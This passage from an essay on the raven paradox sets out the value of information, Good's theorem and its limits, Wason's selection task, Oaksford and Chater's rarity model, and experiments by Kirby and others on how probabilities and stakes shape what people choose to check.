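or about 17 cents. If the raven she looks at is white, she should still decline. Her expected gain from looking first is therefore 0.75 × $1/6, or 12.5 cents, compared with nothing if she decides straight away. The difference between the two is the *value of information*, and it is the most she should pay for the look.

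Looking can still lead her to take a bad bet. There is a one-in-four chance that only half the ravens are black and she sees a black one, in which case she will take a bet that loses an average of $1.50. The 12.5-cent value of looking already allows for this. If the bet has to be on one of the nine ravens she hasn't seen, seeing a black raven raises her probability that the next one is black only to about 0.815, and looking is worth 5.6 cents.

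### Good's theorem

In 1967, the year of his white shoe paper, I. J. Good published a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", proving that free evidence never lowers a person's expected payoff. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If a probability is always relative to some body of evidence, the probability based on what we know now is already correct, so why collect more evidence?

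Good's answer is that more evidence leads to better decisions. Someone who decides without looking has to choose one act, such as betting or declining, whatever the observation would have shown. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result. She could also ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, so she can't expect to do worse. In symbols,

Σ P(e) × max U(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × U(a | e).

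Here U(a | e) is the expected payoff of act a given result e, Σ sums over the possible results, and max picks the best act. The left side is her expected payoff if she looks first, and the right side is her expected payoff if she decides straight away. The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the result, so an observation is worth something only if it could change what she does.

Janina Hosiasson and Frank Ramsey both proved this before Good. Hosiasson, who later wrote about the ravens as Hosiasson-Lindenbaum, published the result in 1931, and Ramsey had it in notes he never published. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks their main contribution was to define the value of gathering evidence in terms of the decisions it leads to. The theorem follows easily from that definition.

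This depends on several assumptions. Looking must cost no money and have no other drawback, such as the dealer withdrawing his offer when he sees the bettor look. It also mustn't affect the colour of the next raven, as it might if she frightened away the white ones. Finally, she must expect to update by Bayes's theorem and then choose the act with the highest expected payoff. If she knows that seeing one black raven will make her reckless, she may do better not to look.

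The theorem also assumes exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't hold for people with imprecise probabilities, on the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Suppose a woman has no idea what colour ravens are, so her probability that the next one is black ranges from 0 to 1. She accepts a bet only if it is good at every probability in her range. A dealer offers her a bet that wins $3 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $2 if it lands tails. Her expected gain is 50 cents, so she should accept.

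Before she does, he offers to tell her for free whether the coin "matches" the next raven. They match if the coin is heads and the raven is black, or if the coin is tails and the raven is some other colour. If he says they match, the coin is heads exactly when the raven is black, and her probability of heads now covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If he says they don't match, the coin is heads exactly when the raven isn't black, and her probability of heads again covers the whole range. She will turn down the good bet whatever he tells her, so she has a reason not to listen.

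Pettigrew notes that the theorem can also fail in some rival decision theories, including Lara Buchak's, which lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. The theorem holds for a bettor who has exact probabilities and cares only about average winnings.

### One shoe or forty

Suppose that, instead of looking at a raven, the bettor can check whether a randomly chosen non-black thing is a raven. If H is true, it can't be. If only half the ravens are black, 5 of the 495 non-black things are ravens, so the probability of a non-raven is 490/495. Finding a non-raven therefore confirms H, but raises its probability only from 0.500 to 0.503. The probability that the next raven is black rises from 0.750 to 0.751, which is still below the threshold. If the thing is a white raven, that probability falls to 0.5. She will decline the bet either way, so the observation is worth nothing to her, even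 though a non-raven would confirm both H and the prediction she is betting on.

A bettor who stands to lose only $2 has a threshold of 2/3, so she already means to bet. Looking helps her only if she sees a white raven and decides not to bet. The table gives the value of a single look for each bettor.

| Picked at random from | Value if she could lose $4 | Value if she could lose $2 |
|---|---|---|
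| The ravens | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| All 500 things | 0.25 cents | 0.25 cents |
| The non-black things | 0 | 0.25 cents |

Observations that are worth nothing individually can be worth something together, just as Karmon's tiny amounts of support add up. Suppose the bettor who could lose $4 looks at 40 non-black things, putting each one back before the next is picked, and none is a raven. The likelihood ratio for H is (495/490)⁴⁰, or about 1.50, and the probability of a black raven in the bet rises to 0.8001. That is just enough for her to bet, and 39 non-ravens would leave her just short. Looking at 40 things is worth only about 0.03 cents, because the bet is then barely worth taking. She would have to look at 69 for this to be worth more than looking at a single raven.

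This matters once looking costs money. If each look costs one cent, she should look at up to seven ravens, again putting each one back, stop if she sees a white one, and bet if all seven are black. Her average profit is then about 45 cents after costs. She shouldn't look at any non-black things if each look costs more than about 0.3 cents, even if she stops at the first white raven.

The naturalist has nothing at stake, but she can still prefer one observation to another if she wants her probabilities to be accurate. Pettigrew describes a version of the theorem that Graham Oddie proved in 1997, which says that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's probabilities. One measure of her inaccuracy is the squared difference between her probability for H and its truth value (1 if H is true, 0 if false). It starts at 0.25. Looking at a raven reduces it to 0.167 on average,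 and looking at a non-black thing reduces it to 0.249 on average. So the shoe that is worth nothing to the bettor has some value for the naturalist, although the raven reduces her expected inaccuracy about 66 times as much.

Vindrola and Crupi (2022), in *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason*, recommend accuracy as a goal to critics such as Brössel and Huber, who think that Bayesian epistemology offers methods without a goal. Accuracy suits the naturalist well as a goal, but the bettor already has one, and greater accuracy is useful to her only if it might change her bet.

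### More of the same, or something new

The same method helps a bettor decide which ravens to look at. The bettor who had seen 1,000 black ravens in Britain gave a probability of 0.949 that an Arctic raven is black, and seeing more British ravens could not raise it above 0.95.

Suppose someone offers her a bet on an Arctic raven that would win her $1 or lose her $24. Her probability is below the threshold of 0.96, so she should decline. Looking at another British raven is worth nothing, and so is looking at another million if they are all black. But one black Arctic raven would raise her probability to about 0.981, above the threshold, and the chance to look at one is worth 51 cents. So Ward's researcher, who leaves Britain for the Arctic after seeing plenty of black ravens, does what a bettor in this position should do.

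### What people choose to look at

Psychologists have studied a similar choice since the 1960s. In Peter Wason's *selection task*, an experimenter shows people four cards, marked A, K, 2 and 7, and explains that every card has a letter on one face and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number.

The rule has the same form as H. If vowels stand for ravens and even numbers for black things, the A is a raven of unknown colour, the 7 is a non-black thing that might be a raven, the 2 is a black thing, and the K is a non-raven. *Hempel Meets Wason* (1994) compares people's usual answers with their reaction to the raven paradox.

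Only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule, so Wason thought people should turn over the A and the 7. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites early results in which only 4 per cent of people did this. Another 46 per cent chose the A and the 2, and 33 per cent chose the A alone. The paper also pools results from 34 versions of the task in 13 studies, with 845 participants in all.

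| Card | Raven equivalent | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | raven | 89% |
| 2 | black thing | 62% |
| 7 | non-black thing | 25% |
| K | non-raven | 16% |

According to Vindrola and Crupi, Wason's results have been replicated many times. Explaining the mistake does not always correct it. In one of Wason's studies, only 42 per cent of participants chose the right pair of cards after the experimenter had discussed the task with them step by step and then turned over the odd number to reveal a vowel.

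### Is it a mistake?

Oaksford and Chater argued that these choices could be rational for people who want to reduce their uncertainty. They measured uncertainty in bits. Someone who gives a hypothesis probability p has an uncertainty of

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit if p is 0.5, and 0 if she is certain either way. The expected information gain from a card is the average drop in uncertainty over the things that might be on its other side. Oaksford and Chater supposed that people compare the rule with just one rival, that letters and numbers are unrelated.

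They also assumed that the share of vowels, and the share of consonants with even numbers, did not depend on whether the rule was true. Rinard made the same choice for ravens, and it has the same effect here, so the number on the back of the K is no evidence about the rule. The value of the other cards depends on how common vowels and even numbers are. The table gives the expected gain in bits for someone who starts out undecided, first if 10 per cent of cards have vowels and 10 per cent of the consonants have even numbers, and then if both figures are 50 per cent.

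| Card | Both 10% | Both 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| K | 0 | 0 |

When vowels are rare, a 7 will almost certainly have a consonant on the back whether or not the rule is true, so turning it over is unlikely to teach us much. A vowel behind the 2 would be surprising if letters and numbers were unrelated, but not if the rule were true. Oaksford and Chater think people assume by default that the things mentioned in a rule are rare. They consider this *rarity assumption* sensible because most words apply to only a few things.

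The reported averages have the same order as people's choices, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The averages cover only the probabilities at which the 2 is more informative than the 7, so the 2 was guaranteed to rank above the 7.

Vindrola and Crupi accept that the assumption may be reasonable in many settings, including the raven paradox, but they see no reason to expect fewer even numbers than odd ones on the cards. When they set the share of even numbers at one half and varied the share of vowels widely, the 7 was always more useful than the 2. They conclude that Wason was right and people make a mistake.

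This seems fair for the cards. For ravens, the answer depends on how common black things are as well as on how rare ravens are. On Oaksford and Chater's model, when ravens are extremely rare, a black thing is more informative than a non-black one only if fewer than about 29 per cent of things other than ravens are black. A raven is far more informative than either, so people who want to know about ravens have good reason to look at ravens first.

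Which cards are worth turning over also depends on the question. Wason asked about the four cards on the table, and turning over the A and the 7 settles whether those obey the rule. Most Bayesians have assumed that people want to know about a larger deck from which the cards came. Turning over the 2 can then provide useful evidence, even though that card can't break the rule.

Jonathan Evans and David Over objected to measuring usefulness by the drop in uncertainty. If a person's probability for a hypothesis rises from 0.25 to 0.75, her uncertainty in bits doesn't change, but she has learned something. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that an equivalent measure meets this concern. That measure is never negative, and it gives each card the same expected value as the drop in uncertainty does.

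Neither measure gives the value of an observation to the bettor. Looking at one non-black thing in the world of 500 objects has an expected information gain of about 0.005 bits but is worth nothing to a bettor who could lose $4.

### Changing the probabilities

A better test of the rarity assumption is to change how common things are and see whether people change their choices. In one experiment by Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason, the experimenter kept 15 black shapes in one box and 15 white shapes in another. Participants knew how many shapes there were of each colour, and that each was a triangle or a circle. They had to find out whether all the triangles were black while asking to see as few shapes as possible.

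Everyone asked to see all 15 white shapes, and nobody asked for more than nine of the black ones. So people can test "all ravens are black" by looking at non-black things when there are only a few of them and they might well be ravens. This makes it hard to believe that people neglect the 7 card simply because they don't understand contraposition.

Kris Kirby (1994) varied how common the equivalent of ravens was. His participants checked whether a computer had made mistakes in printing cards with a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or minus sign on the other. Some were given the rule that a card with a 0 must have a plus, and others the rule that a card with any number from 1 to 1,000 must have a plus. A minus card is much more likely to break the second rule, because that rule covers nearly every card. Oaksford and Chater report that 49 per cent of people chose the minus card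 with the first rule and 73 per cent with the second.

In Kirby's next experiment, the rule covered 1, 50 or 90 per cent of the numbers, and 40, 53 and 61 per cent of people, respectively, chose the minus card. In a third experiment, 26, 39 and 39 per cent chose it. People seem to look at the equivalent of non-black things more often when ravens are common, though the effect is not always large.

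Later results were mixed. Oaksford, Chater and Grainger (1999) varied the probabilities in four experiments. The results of the first, with 128 participants, only partly agreed with the model. Sutherland, in *The Role of Probability in Indicative and Deontic Conditionals*, found evidence that people used probabilities in a revised version of the task. In *Optimal data selection* (2003), Oaksford and Chater reviewed the tests of their model, including experiments that seemed to contradict it, and concluded that some version of it was still the best account of people's choices.

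People also take rare outcomes that fit a hypothesis to support it more strongly than common ones, as Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen found in 2000. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007) discuss why, when people judge whether two things go together, cases where both are present affect the judgement most and cases where both are absent affect it least. If the two things are being a raven and being black, a black raven has both and a white shoe has neither. They offer a Bayesian explanation, so it need not be a mistake to give black ravens more weight.

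### Changing the payoffs

In a fourth experiment, Kirby changed what people stood to lose. Participants had to enforce the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. One card showed a customer drinking beer, and others showed customers aged 19, 12 and 4 whose drinks were hidden. Some participants also read that their employer could fire them for checking an innocent customer, and others read that he could fire them for missing a guilty one. The table gives the share who chose each card.

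| Instructions | Beer | Aged 19 | Aged 12 | Aged 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 91% | 86% | 76% | 71% |
| Fired for checking the innocent | 80% | 81% | 47% | 39% |
| Fired for missing the guilty | 92% | 97% | 86% | 80% |

Kirby expected people to apply the payoff threshold, expressed as odds instead of probabilities, and check a card if the odds of finding a violation were high enough given the consequences of each kind of mistake. The results mostly agree. The threat of being fired for a needless check hardly affected how many people checked the 19-year-old, who might well be drinking beer, but it almost halved the number who checked the 4-year-old. A promised bonus for catching a guilty customer had no similar effect. Kirby suggested that the bonus was a milder incentive than losing a job, and that people give losses more weight than gains.

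Oaksford and Chater fitted these results closely with a model in which people choose the cards with the highest expected payoff. To do so, they assumed a 40 per cent chance that a 4-year-old in the bar was ignoring the rule, which is high. More likely, some participants checked every underage customer without thinking much about the odds.

A bartender's task also differs from the naturalist's, because a white raven shows that H is false, whereas a child with a beer breaks the drinking rule without showing that there is no such rule. The bartender is more like the bettor, who also has to act on what she finds. Kirby's results suggest that people can consider the stakes when they choose what to look at, at least in familiar situations where a mistake has obvious consequences.

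### Testing Peden's account

Peden's explanation of the paradox is about what people count as evidence for a given wording, so these experiments don't test it. He proposed his own tests in 2020 but had no new evidence at the time. He expected most people who reject a white shoe as evidence for "all ravens are black" to accept it as evidence for "all non-black things are non-ravens", or for a wording that suggests no prediction.

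Comparing the two wordings would be a good test because it could separate his explanation from the usual Bayesian one. Many Bayesians say that people mistake tiny support for none. The shoe gives both wordings the same tiny support, so people who make this mistake should reject it as evidence for either. Peden credits this point to Israel Scheffler, who made it in 1968.

A Bayesian could answer that people don't realise the two wordings are equivalent. Peden finds this unconvincing, since Quine understood contraposition and still thought there was something wrong with counting a shoe as evidence that all ravens are black. Peden proposes that an experiment could deal with the objection by first checking that each participant accepts the equivalence.

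Ravens may not be the best subject, because it is doubtful whether people treat "all ravens are black" as an ordinary factual claim. Peden suggests "all panther mushrooms are poisonous" instead. The version that suggests no prediction would be "everything is a non-panther mushroom or poisonous or both", and the experimenter would have to make sure participants understood it.

The card experiments suggest that all these negatives could be a problem. Evans and J. S. Lynch found in 1973 that people tend to choose the cards a rule names, even if the rule says "not". For example, given the rule "if a card does not have an A, it does not have a 2", they tend to pick the A and the 2. Later studies found this mostly for the second half of the rule. If people treat "all non-black things are non-ravens" the same way, they will think of ravens and black things, and the white shoe may seem irrelevant.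 Peden's prediction could then fail even if he is right about what people mean by evidence.

An experimenter could avoid this by using a basket that contains only panther mushrooms and chanterelles. "All the panther mushrooms are poisonous" is then equivalent to "all the edible ones are chanterelles", and neither sentence contains a "not". Each participant would read one of the sentences, learn that somebody had picked an edible mushroom at random and found it was a chanterelle, and say whether this was evidence for the sentence. They could also say how much they would pay for a ticket that wins if the next panther mushroom is poisonous. If Peden is right, people who read the sentence about edible mushrooms should be able to accept the chanterelle as evidence without offering more for the ticket.
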